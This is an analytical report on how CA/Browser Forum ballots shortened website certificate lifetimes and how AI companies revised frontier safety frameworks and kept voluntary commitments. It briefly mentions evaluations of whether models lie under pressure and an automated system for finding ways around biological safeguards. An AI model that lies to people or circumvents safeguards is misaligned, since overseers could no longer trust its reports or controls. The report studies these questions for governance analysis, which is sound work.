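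A certificate records who controlled a domain on the day of the check. If the owner later sells the domain, or a thief copies the site's private key, the old certificate may keep working until it expires. Issuers can revoke a certificate early, but browsers do not reliably detect the revocation. A shorter lifetime limits the damage but requires more frequent renewals, which are a burden for owners who do them by hand.

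The 2012 rules allowed certificates to last 60 months, falling to 39 months for most new ones from April 2015. Members have since voted five times on shorter limits:

| Ballot | Proposed limit | Issuers, yes–no | Browser makers, yes–no | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 185, February 2017 | 398 days | 1–24 | 2–2 | Failed |
| 193, March 2017 | 825 days | 24–0 | 5–0 | Passed |
| SC22, September 2019 | 398 days | 11–20 | 7–0 | Failed |
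| SC31, July 2020 | 398 days, with other browser rules | 15–4 | 5–0 | Passed |
| SC-081v3, April 2025 | 47 days by 2029 | 25–0 | 4–0 | Passed |

According to the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot 185*, Let's Encrypt was the only issuer to support the first proposal, which came from Google. Among the browser makers, Google and Mozilla voted yes, Microsoft and the Chinese company Qihoo 360 voted no, and Apple abstained. Three weeks later the issuers passed their own compromise of 825 days, a little over two years. The Forum's *Ballot 193* (2017) records that Entrust, an issuer, proposed it.

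By 2019 the browser makers were united. Google's case for trying again, set out in the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2*, was partly about how long mistakes could last. An issuer could rely on a check that was 825 days old to issue a certificate valid for another 825 days, so a mistake might last four and a half years. The proposal would reduce that to a little over two years.

Entrust led the opposition. In *Ballot SC22* (Bailey 2019), its representative objected that nobody had produced a comprehensive security analysis. Three issuers had surveyed their customers, and 82% of the 3,850 organisations that replied were opposed. At least 70% of respondents to DigiCert's and Entrust's surveys had not automated their renewals at all. The security researcher Scott Helme thought some of the survey questions were loaded or vague, and suspected that issuers were using their customers as an excuse.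 To Helme's knowledge, only about five issuers supported ACME, the standard method of automatic renewal. He also predicted that the browser makers would make their next attempt outside the Forum.

At the Forum's meeting in February 2020, Apple announced that, under new conditions for its own root store, certificates issued from 1 September could last no more than 398 days (Entrust, *Apple announces 398 day maximum certificate lifetime*, 2020). Chrome adopted the same limit from the same date (Chromium, *Certificate Lifetimes*).

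Some issuers thought that Apple would simply reject certificates that were valid for too long, so they could keep selling two-year certificates to sites with few visitors on Apple devices. Dean Coclin of DigiCert had thought so too, but reported in *Apple's announcement on 1 year certs during F2F* (Coclin 2020) that Apple would treat each such certificate as a breach of its policy and might remove the issuer altogether. The rule therefore covered every publicly trusted certificate an issuer sold, whichever browser the site's visitors used.

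The issuers' veto gained them five months, since the rejected proposal would have taken effect in April 2020. At the Forest Stewardship Council, companies used their veto to delay a traceability rule for three years.

### Browser power or cheaper automation

Issuers' support for shorter certificate lifetimes grew from one vote in 2017 to 25 in 2025. They may have given in to the browser makers, or automation may have removed their reason to object.

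The July 2020 vote offers the best test, because it came ten months after SC22 failed. The new ballot copied browser makers' separate requirements, including the 398-day limit, into the common rules. The voter lists in the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC031* (2020) and those from 2019 show that 12 of the 20 issuers that had opposed SC22 voted again. Seven now voted yes, four voted no and one abstained. Automation can hardly have spread fast enough in ten months to explain the seven switches.

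In 2019, a "no" vote preserved the 825-day limit. By 2020, Apple had set a 398-day limit that issuers would have to follow whatever the result, so a "no" would only have made the common rules differ from Apple's. Most issuers accepted the new limit without necessarily changing their minds. In *VOTING BEGINS* (Zacharopoulos 2020), the Greek issuer HARICA voted yes but still called the limit controversial.

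Automation helps explain which issuers supported shorter lifetimes early on. Let's Encrypt, the only issuer to support the one-year limit in 2017, had built its whole service around automatic renewal. Three issuers that opposed the limit in 2017, including Comodo (renamed Sectigo by 2019), supported it in 2019, before any browser maker had imposed it. They may have changed their votes simply because the 2019 proposal was a smaller cut, from 825 days rather than 39 months.

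The 2025 vote is harder to interpret. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) reduces the maximum lifetime of a certificate in stages, to 200 days in March 2026, 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029. From then on, issuers must also repeat their check of who controls a domain if the last check is more than ten days old. A mistaken check could therefore affect a site for at most 57 days, compared with four and a half years under the 2019 rules.

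Issuers now had commercial reasons to agree. *TLS Certificate Lifetimes Will Officially Reduce to 47 Days* (Davidson 2025) explains that DigiCert charges by annual subscription, so customers pay the same however often they replace certificates, and that it sells tools to automate replacement. Sectigo, which endorsed the ballot, also sells such tools (*CA/Browser Forum passes ballot to reduce SSL/TLS certificates to 47 day maximum*, Sectigo 2025). A 47-day limit makes manual renewal impractical, which should increase demand for these tools.

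But Apple proposed the ballot, and Google had already been promoting a 90-day limit, so issuers had good reason to expect a shorter limit however they voted. *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days*, by AppViewX, a company that sells certificate management software, reports that HARICA had thought 100 days would be enough, but HARICA still voted yes. Nine of the issuers that had opposed SC22 voted in 2025 under the same names. Six supported the new limits and three, including Entrust, abstained. Almost half of the 25 supporters had not voted on SC22, so part of the swing came from a change in who voted.

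Browser power clearly explains the 2020 change better than automation does. In 2025, automation probably made the cut in certificate lifetimes tolerable, and attractive to some issuers, while pressure from browser makers determined whether it happened and how large it was. The two explanations overlap because each cut gave website owners another reason to automate. Issuers proposed only one reduction in these five ballots, the 825-day compromise, after they had defeated a stricter proposal.

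### Removing an issuer

The threat of removal from the root stores lies behind these votes. The major browser makers quickly withdrew trust in DigiNotar, within days of each other, and the company collapsed. Its customers, including the Dutch government, had about a week to replace tens of thousands of certificates. Larger issuers such as Comodo and Verisign had also suffered breaches but, according to ACM Queue, escaped similar consequences. Asghari and colleagues argued that the market leaders were more or less too big to fail, because removing one would block visitors from a large part of the web.

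Symantec, which had acquired Verisign's certificate business, tested that argument. In 2015 it admitted issuing 23 test certificates without the domain owners' knowledge. In *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi 2015), a Google engineer reported finding several more questionable certificates with a few minutes' work in Certificate Transparency logs, which are public records of issued certificates. New problems emerged in January 2017. Symantec had let at least four outside organisations issue certificates without proper supervision, and Google said the number of affected certificates had grown from a reported 127 to at least 30,000. Symantec called the larger figure misleading and said nobody had been harmed.

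Symantec had issued more than 30% of all valid certificates in early 2015, so Google did not want to reject them overnight. Google warned that people who saw too many security warnings would learn to ignore them, and would blame the browser if only one browser showed the warnings. In March 2017 it proposed to phase the certificates out over a series of Chrome releases, starting that June. After months of debate, it moved the first deadline for existing certificates to April 2018 and set the final one for October 2018, about a year and a half after the proposal (Google, *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates*, 2017). Symantec chose to sell its certificate business to DigiCert.

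The case against Entrust rested on its compliance record, not on a break-in. In June 2024, *Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store* (Dickson 2024) listed repeated violations of the Baseline Requirements, some of them "willful", along with late incident reports and six years of broken promises to improve. Entrust's chief executive told customers that the events had "no security implications", as quoted in Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024*. Google still decided to reject new Entrust certificates, whereas the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had never expelled a member for falling short. To limit the disruption, Google rejected only certificates issued after 11 November 2024 and advised site owners to switch to another issuer (*Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, 2024). Older certificates worked until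 they expired.

Shorter lifetimes make this sanction easier to use. When certificates could last 825 days, a browser maker that stopped accepting an issuer's new certificates might have had to wait more than two years for the old ones to expire. With a 47-day limit, it will wait less than seven weeks. Google made a similar argument in 2017, when it proposed a nine-month limit for Symantec's new certificates so that customers could move quickly if Google had to take further action.

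### Objections to the browser makers' power

A few large companies hold this power, and they can use it without others' agreement. Apple introduced the 398-day limit a few months after the Forum voted it down. In the mailing-list thread *Upcoming limits on trusted certificates* (May 2020), a participant complained that Apple had explained details by email but had not put them in its published policy. Very few organisations cast the browser makers' votes in the Forum. Only two browser makers voted on a set of minor corrections in February 2026, compared with 24 issuers, according to *Initial Vote Results on Ballot SC095v3* (Zacharopoulos 2026).

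Some gatekeepers also compete with the companies they judge. Google has its own issuer, Google Trust Services, but votes in the Forum as a browser maker. When Google acted against Symantec, a participant in the forum thread *Intent to Deprecate and Remove* asked whether Google's plans to issue certificates were a motive. There is little evidence for this. Google published its reasons, and Mozilla, which does not sell certificates, had proposed an earlier deadline than the one Google finally chose. Still, the one-vote rule only stops a company from voting twice and does not remove the conflict of interest. An issuer that depends on Google's approval may also hesitate to oppose Google in a public vote.

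The most serious objection is that the burden of browser makers' demands falls on website owners, who spend staff time meeting them and suffer outages when they miss a renewal. When Google announced its plan for Symantec, one site owner protested that it would punish thousands of innocent bystanders. Browser makers have some reason to consider these burdens, because their users are annoyed when websites stop working. But they may give them too little weight, and website owners have no vote with which to object. In 2019, Entrust suggested a joint committee that would include website owners, which would have addressed this problem.

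Apple's proposal to limit certificates to 47 days cited research on certificates that stay valid after a domain changes owners, and acknowledged that nobody could work out every effect in advance. The limit falls in stages, which leaves time to change course. It is still reasonable to question whether the last step, from 100 days to 47, is worth the trouble. A gatekeeper strong enough to keep a standard from weakening can also make it stricter than the evidence supports.

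### Why this gatekeeper was effective

Browser makers could see when issuers broke the rules. Every certificate states when it starts and expires, so software can automatically check that it doesn't exceed the limit on how long certificates may last. Public logs also let outsiders search for certificates that should not exist. Poor security inside an issuer is much harder to see. DigiNotar had no anti-virus protection and had missed thirty critical updates, and neither its auditors nor the browser makers had acted on this before the break-in.

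Browsers could also refuse most issuers without much disruption, because many others sold nearly identical certificates. Larger issuers were more disruptive to remove. Removing DigiNotar took days, while removing Symantec took a year and a half, even though Symantec's failures went back years.

Finally, issuers had no other market for public website certificates. Timber that fails one label's criteria can still sell under another, but a website owner wants a certificate that works in every major browser. An issuer therefore has to satisfy all the main root stores, which in practice means following the strictest rule that any of them sets. One browser maker can tighten the rules for every issuer, even if the others are more lenient. The browser makers' control does not extend to companies' internal networks, where administrators can choose which issuers to trust. Even after Google's decision,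 administrators could configure Chrome to keep accepting certificates from Entrust.

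## How the texts of AI safety frameworks have changed

No one outside an AI company has the power over its frontier safety framework that browser makers have over certificates. Anthropic has revised its framework eight times and publishes a change log, and its record is the fullest available of how companies revise their own frameworks.

To compare the texts, suppose that a company has trained a model that could help experts create a new kind of biological weapon, which puts it past a capability threshold. The company has not finished the safeguards that its framework calls for, such as security strong enough to stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing the model. A rival then releases an equally capable model without comparable safeguards. May the company release its own model as it is?

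### Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more dangerous models. ASL-2 was for the models of the time and ASL-3 for the next step up. The policy left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because, as Anthropic (2026) explained, it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away. Anthropic promised that if its models became too dangerous for its existing safeguards, it would pause training or delay deployment until the safeguards caught up.

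The 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen these restrictions in response to someone else's behaviour only in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic would also have had to consult governments and, as far as possible, make its case in public. A commercial rival's release would have fallen far short of this standard, so Anthropic would have had to wait in the invented case.

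In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the emergency exception with a much broader clause about competitors. The new clause let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would then add little to the danger. If it lowered its safeguards, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation. It did not promise to keep its safeguards better than the rival's. In the invented case, Anthropic could release its model if it judged the rival's release dangerous enough.

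The clause was a form of erosion because it allowed less protection against the same risk on the grounds of what rivals might do. It was also easy to miss, since the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists eleven notable changes from October 2024 but not the broader exception. Anthropic described itself there as "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards.

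Some of the other changes in 2024 look more like adaptation. Anthropic had promised to test its models at least every three months, and extended the interval to six. Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had completed one round of tests three days late, and said the short interval led to rushed work. That is evidence about what works, but a longer interval also gives a dangerous ability more time to go unnoticed. Anthropic also stopped relying on tests chosen in advance and required its staff to make a positive case that a model was far from each threshold, which put the burden of proof on those who wanted to proceed.

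Anthropic followed with two smaller revisions in 2025. In March, it added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes, but dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below, explaining that dangerous abilities do not come in neat levels. In May, it changed a footnote about who the ASL-3 security standard did not have to stop. The exclusion had already covered employees working for a highly sophisticated foreign state, and was widened to sophisticated insiders in general.

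Anthropic did at least justify the May change in terms of risk. It argued that the main biological danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, and that few employees would be capable of stealing the model. But it cited no new finding, and without evidence that the old requirement was unnecessary, the change counts as erosion, though a small one. Anthropic also narrowed the standard in the same month that it first put ASL-3 into effect, which invites suspicion that it could not meet the original.

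### Version 3.0 and the end of the pause commitment

As late as May 2025, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. It dropped this commitment in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite that took effect in February. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations alone. This table simplifies three of the thresholds:

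| What AI can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Help people with basic training make known biological or chemical weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | Show that small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help experts make new biological or chemical weapons | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses and advise governments | Show the same for well-funded attackers, probably with much stronger security |
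| Automate or greatly speed up AI research | Research better security, log all critical work, test alignment and publish reviewed reports | Show that neither states nor insiders, including the chief executive, could misuse the models |

"Much stronger security" means roughly the fourth of five levels on a scale from RAND, a research organisation. Anthropic only recommends that level to the industry, so in the hypothetical case it could release its model without reaching it. It would still need the ASL-3 protections.

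The new text is stricter than the old one for the least dangerous of these thresholds. Under the 2024 clause, Anthropic could have lowered its ASL-3 protections against known weapons if a rival had none. It now says it will maintain or improve these protections, which it already had in place, regardless of what others do. But it withdrew its promise about safeguards it had yet to build.

Anthropic still promises to delay, but only in two situations. If it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has "strong evidence" that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Neither situation applies in the hypothetical case, because the rival has caught up and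 has poor safeguards.

This reverses the default rule. Under the 2024 clause, Anthropic had to keep its safeguards unless it concluded that a rival was dangerously careless. Since February 2026, it has had to delay only if it can establish that it is well ahead or that everyone else is careful. If Anthropic is unsure, it can now go ahead, whereas before it had to keep its safeguards. The 2013 change to the organic sunset vote had a similar effect, because it made a divided board keep an exemption rather than end it. Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. Being well ahead is also rare. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as saying that leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

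In exchange, Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining the dangers of its models and why it thinks the benefits justify them. If it considers the risk from the whole industry high and relies partly on the argument that its own models add little, the report must compare its safeguards with its competitors'. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. The Trust's members have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. Their approval is the policy's closest equivalent to the technical council's veto at the Science Based Targets initiative, but it is required only when Anthropic itself says that competition is central to its case.

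Anthropic also began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists dated goals for its safety work. It calls these public goals rather than "hard commitments", and says it will try not to lower one just because it cannot reach it. Anthropic reports that it met one goal more than two months early, when an automated system for finding ways around its biological safeguards matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons.

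Anthropic's stated reasons for dropping the pause commitment show that the change was erosion. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the most careless developers would set the pace. It added that "this situation has not yet arisen", so it was responding to a forecast about competitors rather than to a finding about the danger.

Anthropic did have new evidence on other points. Its models now passed most of the quick biological tests, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing these tests did not show that the risk was high either. Even a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results. This evidence supports Anthropic's decision to replace fixed lists of controls with broader arguments about safety. RAND had also judged its own highest security level "currently not possible". But a safeguard that is hard to build, or a threshold that is hard to measure,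 may be just as necessary as before, as with the banks' 1.5°C target.

### Four more versions in five months

Anthropic revised the policy again in April (twice), May and July 2026. Not all of these changes went in the same direction:

| Version | Change | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.1, April | Says explicitly that Anthropic may pause even when no commitment requires it | Little, as it was already free to |
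| 3.2, April | Lets the Trust demand outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Stricter |
| 3.3, May | Redefines the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons | Mixed |
| 3.4, July | Makes the threshold for automated research harder to meet | Looser |
| 3.4, July | Guarantees unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff | Looser |
| 3.4, July | Requires Anthropic to disclose when it has redacted a public report | Stricter |

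The Trust's new powers matter because Anthropic previously only had to consult it about reviewers. The experiment in Gujarat suggests that inspectors are more honest when the firm they inspect does not choose them. The Trust is still part of Anthropic, and the policy does not specify who pays the reviewers, but it bars people with a financial interest in the company.

The May change made the threshold for new weapons harder to meet in one respect and easier in another. Before, a model crossed it if it could significantly help, for example, a moderately funded team of experts. Now the model must be able to replace a type of specialist so rare that there may be only hundreds in the world. But the weapon no longer has to be capable of damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19; comparable damage is enough. A model might therefore have met either definition without meeting the other. Anthropic said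 the new definition better matched the threat it was worried about but gave no evidence for this in the change log, so outsiders cannot tell whether the change was adaptation.

Anthropic has changed its threshold for automated research more than once, and the details affect what the company has to do. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), a model that could replace all the company's researchers would meet the threshold, and so would a doubling in the speed of AI progress that was plausibly due to automation. Anthropic measures progress as a multiple, so doubling the speed means squaring the multiple. If systems would become 9 times better in a year without much help from AI, doubling the speed would make them 81 times better in that year, as much as they would otherwise improve in two.

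Under the April definition, in version 3.1, Anthropic compared actual progress with its estimate of progress without AI's help. Since July it has also had to compare actual progress with the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI helped much. Suppose that systems once improved 9-fold a year, that new obstacles would have cut this to 3-fold, and that AI researchers keep it at 9-fold. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without them, since a 9-fold improvement would take two years at 3-fold a year, but it is no faster than it used to be. Such a case could have met the April definition but cannot meet the July one.

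Anthropic explained that the threshold was meant to detect the start of runaway improvement, and that steady progress might continue at the same speed. That is a reasonable argument about what to measure, but it is not evidence that a company whose progress depends so heavily on AI needs less oversight. Once a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic must get outside review if it redacts important parts of the Risk Report, and both remaining promises to delay apply only to such models. Based on what Anthropic has published, the July change is closer to erosion than to adaptation.

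METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, a week after the new definition took effect, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in a stock market filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. One day earlier, it had said that its newest released model probably did not meet the threshold. The promises to delay depend on whether particular models are "highly capable", so it is unclear whether the announcement has brought those promises into force.

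Version 3.4 was still the current text in mid-November. Anthropic has since gone further than it requires. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Its chief executive described such measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) as first steps that the company hoped to formalise over time. *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a related plan for a policy framework on the speed of AI research.

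### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework began in December 2023 as a draft covering four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and models that act on their own. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause saying that if a rival releases a model with dangerous abilities and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own safeguards in that area. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

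These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's 2024 clause, which set no minimum. But OpenAI may not need much protection to stay ahead of a careless rival. If OpenAI blocked 95% of dangerous requests and the rival blocked 10%, OpenAI could drop to 20% and still be more protective. Only OpenAI's own judgement about overall risk would prevent this. Like Anthropic's clause, OpenAI's is erosion because it permits less protection in response to a rival's behaviour. OpenAI must announce any reduction, so outsiders would at least know when it had used the clause.

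In the same revision, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers it tracks. It said it would address persuasion by other means, including rules for how its models behave, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. This narrowed the framework's scope, since none of these measures requires a safeguard once a model reaches a set level of persuasive ability. Whether people lost protection depends on how well the other measures work. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold five months later for models that could manipulate people on a large scale.

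Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In February 2025, it revised the framework to describe certain safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, saying they would do society little good unless every relevant company adopted them. It warned that its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether others adopted something similar. A year later, Anthropic similarly distinguished its own plans from its advice to the industry. Google DeepMind's warning is shorter and vaguer than OpenAI's clause, so outsiders have less to hold the company to. But the February 2025 revision also recommended a level of security for each threshold, and Google DeepMind later extended its safety reviews to some models used only internally.

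xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 contains unusually precise limits. One requires that a model answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions in a test. Another requires that it lie less than half the time in a test of honesty under pressure. A precise requirement can still demand very little. xAI also allows itself to release a model that does badly on a test if it expects the benefits to outweigh the risks, for example if a model with hacking skills would help defenders more than attackers.

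The frameworks give these answers in the invented case:

| Framework | May the company release its model? | What it must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 2023 | No | Wait until the safeguards are ready |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | Yes, if the rival seriously endangers the world | Acknowledge the overall risk and press for regulation |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Yes, with ASL-3 protections | Analyse the risk publicly, with approval from the board and Trust if the rival's model is central to its case |
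| OpenAI, April 2025 | Yes, if this adds no meaningful risk | Confirm the facts, announce the change and stay safer than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Probably | Little that is specific to this case |
| xAI, August 2025 | Yes, if it expects the benefits to outweigh the risks | Make that judgement itself |

The answer is a clear no only in the oldest text. In every row, the company itself decides whether the conditions hold, although Anthropic's Trust can withhold approval in some circumstances.

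These frameworks were not very demanding to begin with. Before Anthropic's rewrite, the study of twelve frameworks mentioned earlier was produced by the non-profit SaferAI. In it, Stelling and colleagues scored each text on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, with a median of 18%. A company could have reached 52% by adopting all the best practices already in use at other companies. Almost none of the companies had set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or said which model abilities would make them stop development. The researchers also discussed cases of companies weakening their wording between versions.

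A low score does not show that a company is careless, since the study measured documents and used criteria that suit mature industries better than a new one. But the 52% figure means that many of the missing elements were practical enough for a competitor to have adopted them.

### The argument over Anthropic's rewrite

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic, had been pushing for the change for about a year. The arguments for it concern collective action, perverse incentives and honesty.

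The collective action argument is that a careful company that stops alone may leave the world less safe. In a stag hunt, a firm that promises to keep a costly safeguard whatever others do gets the worst payoff if they drop it. Promising to be as careful as one's rivals makes more sense, but it works only if a firm can act on reasonable confidence that its rivals are being careful. In the earlier example, a firm needed to be just over two-thirds sure. Anthropic asks for "strong evidence" about every competitor with a comparable model, which is a much higher bar. If other companies adopted the same condition, each could wait for proof that the others were careful, and nobody would have to delay.

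The argument about incentives is that if crossing a threshold means halting the company's work, staff have a strong reason to conclude that no model has crossed it, or to define the required safeguards so that they are easy to meet. Anthropic said it could have written weak definitions of ASL-4 and ASL-5 and complied with them, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. Karnofsky felt that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. This is a serious point, and the vehicle inspectors who passed failing cars to keep customers show how easily people bend fixed rules. However, Anthropic could have asked outsiders to decide when a model had crossed a threshold, which would have reduced the temptation while keeping the commitment to pause.

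The honesty argument is that a company should not leave a promise in its policy if it no longer expects to keep it. Anthropic must now say when it thinks its models pose a significant risk, even if they add little to the danger from other companies' models. Under the old policy, admitting such a risk and carrying on would have been awkward.

Critics replied that Anthropic's staff had presented the old policy as binding, and Karnofsky largely accepted this. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might if other developers did not follow similar rules. But he acknowledged that people could easily have believed Anthropic had committed to pausing even if no other developer did, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

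The impression had practical value in recruiting. Amodei says that thousands of people have joined the company, many of them because of some responsible practice, and that rivals then become more interested in that practice. If a company can win recruits with a promise and withdraw it once it becomes hard to keep, its rivals may learn to make the same kind of promise.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the new policy has no checkpoint that a model must pass before release. Anthropic may publish its Risk Reports months apart. It must analyse a significantly more capable model on release, but no rule sets a maximum level of risk. Mowshowitz also worried that Anthropic would lose the practical ability to pause, because the policy no longer requires it to prepare for a pause. A company that has signed contracts and built its budget around the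 next model may be unable to afford to stop, even if it wants to.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, gave the new policy a mixed assessment, which the texts support. Outsiders now get more information about Anthropic's reasoning than under the old policy, and the Trust has gained some real powers. These changes help people notice a bad decision and object to it, but they do not replace a rule against making it.

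Anthropic has since weakened part of its own case. Lotz reports that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. The old policy would have required this sort of pause if the safeguards were not ready, and Anthropic paused without waiting for its rivals to do the same. Six weeks is much easier to bear than an open-ended halt, so the delay does not refute the collective action argument, but it does suggest that Anthropic could have promised limited pauses of its own instead of giving up the commitment entirely.

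## Whether AI companies have kept their commitments

A company can do more or less than its framework requires. Anthropic, for example, delayed training a model for at least six weeks in 2026, after it had dropped its promise to pause. Two large scorecards and a handful of well-documented cases give some idea of what companies have done.

### The promises to the White House

In 2023 fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, to report what the models can do, and to protect model weights, the files someone would need to run a stolen model.

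*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies on their public documents up to the end of 2024. It split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, and a company got a point for each one if it had published enough to show that it had kept that part of its promise. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, ahead of Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%.

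The weakest area was the security of model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven companies scored nothing at all for it. The next weakest was rewarding outsiders who report flaws, at 34%. Scores on single indicators varied even more:

| Part of the promise | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
| --- | --- |
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Report what the model should not be used for | 15 |
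| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Test for every type of risk on the White House's list | 2 |
| Give trust and safety teams enough resources or authority | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Every company described its model's abilities, which also helps to advertise the model. Few showed that they had taken the steps that cost money or gave someone else power over a release. The highest average score, 92%, was for marking AI-generated sound and images, but half of the companies made no such models and automatically received all four points, which added 13 percentage points to their total scores.

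A low score may only mean that a company did not publish what it had done. Only one of the eight commitments included public reporting, and companies have good reasons not to describe their defences against theft in detail, though five published something about theirs. The scoring could also be generous. Meta got its point for protecting children because it worked with child safety groups, even though Wang and colleagues noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

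The scores also don't show whether the promises changed anything, because Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had signed. King and Lenox could compare members of Responsible Care with other chemical companies. The first seven AI companies to sign averaged 69%, and the eight that joined two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already matched the commitments better.

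Wang and colleagues recommended that companies report on their progress six months after making such a promise. The researchers may soon have more promises to check, because in October 2026 the White House and several leading companies released a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomed it as a path towards self-regulation but noted that it leaves questions unanswered.

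### The July 2026 review

WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported that the leading AI companies had "quietly backed away from some safety protocols". The story covered the latest AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sent each of them a survey, which five completed. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

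The headlines were based on a finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a danger threshold. This adds Meta to the companies whose changes are already described. The finding is mainly about the pledges' wording, and does not mean that any of the four had reached a threshold and carried on anyway.

The review's findings about testing are better evidence of the companies' conduct. None of the companies had run trials of how much its flagship model helps people cause harm, and almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers had finished only after the model had been widely used inside the company. No other company disclosed as much about how outside testing related to internal use.

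Mistral, which was not one of the four, was the only company to respond in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). It said the review penalised open models, which businesses can use with their own safety controls. Axios also noted that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the experts share its concerns. A less worried panel might have given higher grades, but anyone can check the finding about pause pledges by comparing the old and new texts.

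Both scorecards put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at the top, and both relied mostly on what companies had published. The institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice.

### Missing documents and disputed breaches

The promise to publish a framework is the easiest commitment to check. Only twelve companies in the world had published one by December 2025, so at least eight of the twenty that signed the Seoul commitments had not. Commercial pressure doesn't explain this well, because a company can publish a framework that requires very little of it, as xAI did. More likely, the companies didn't publish because nobody could make them.

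Whether other alleged violations count as breaches depends on how the text of the commitments is interpreted. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports several of these allegations from the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies.

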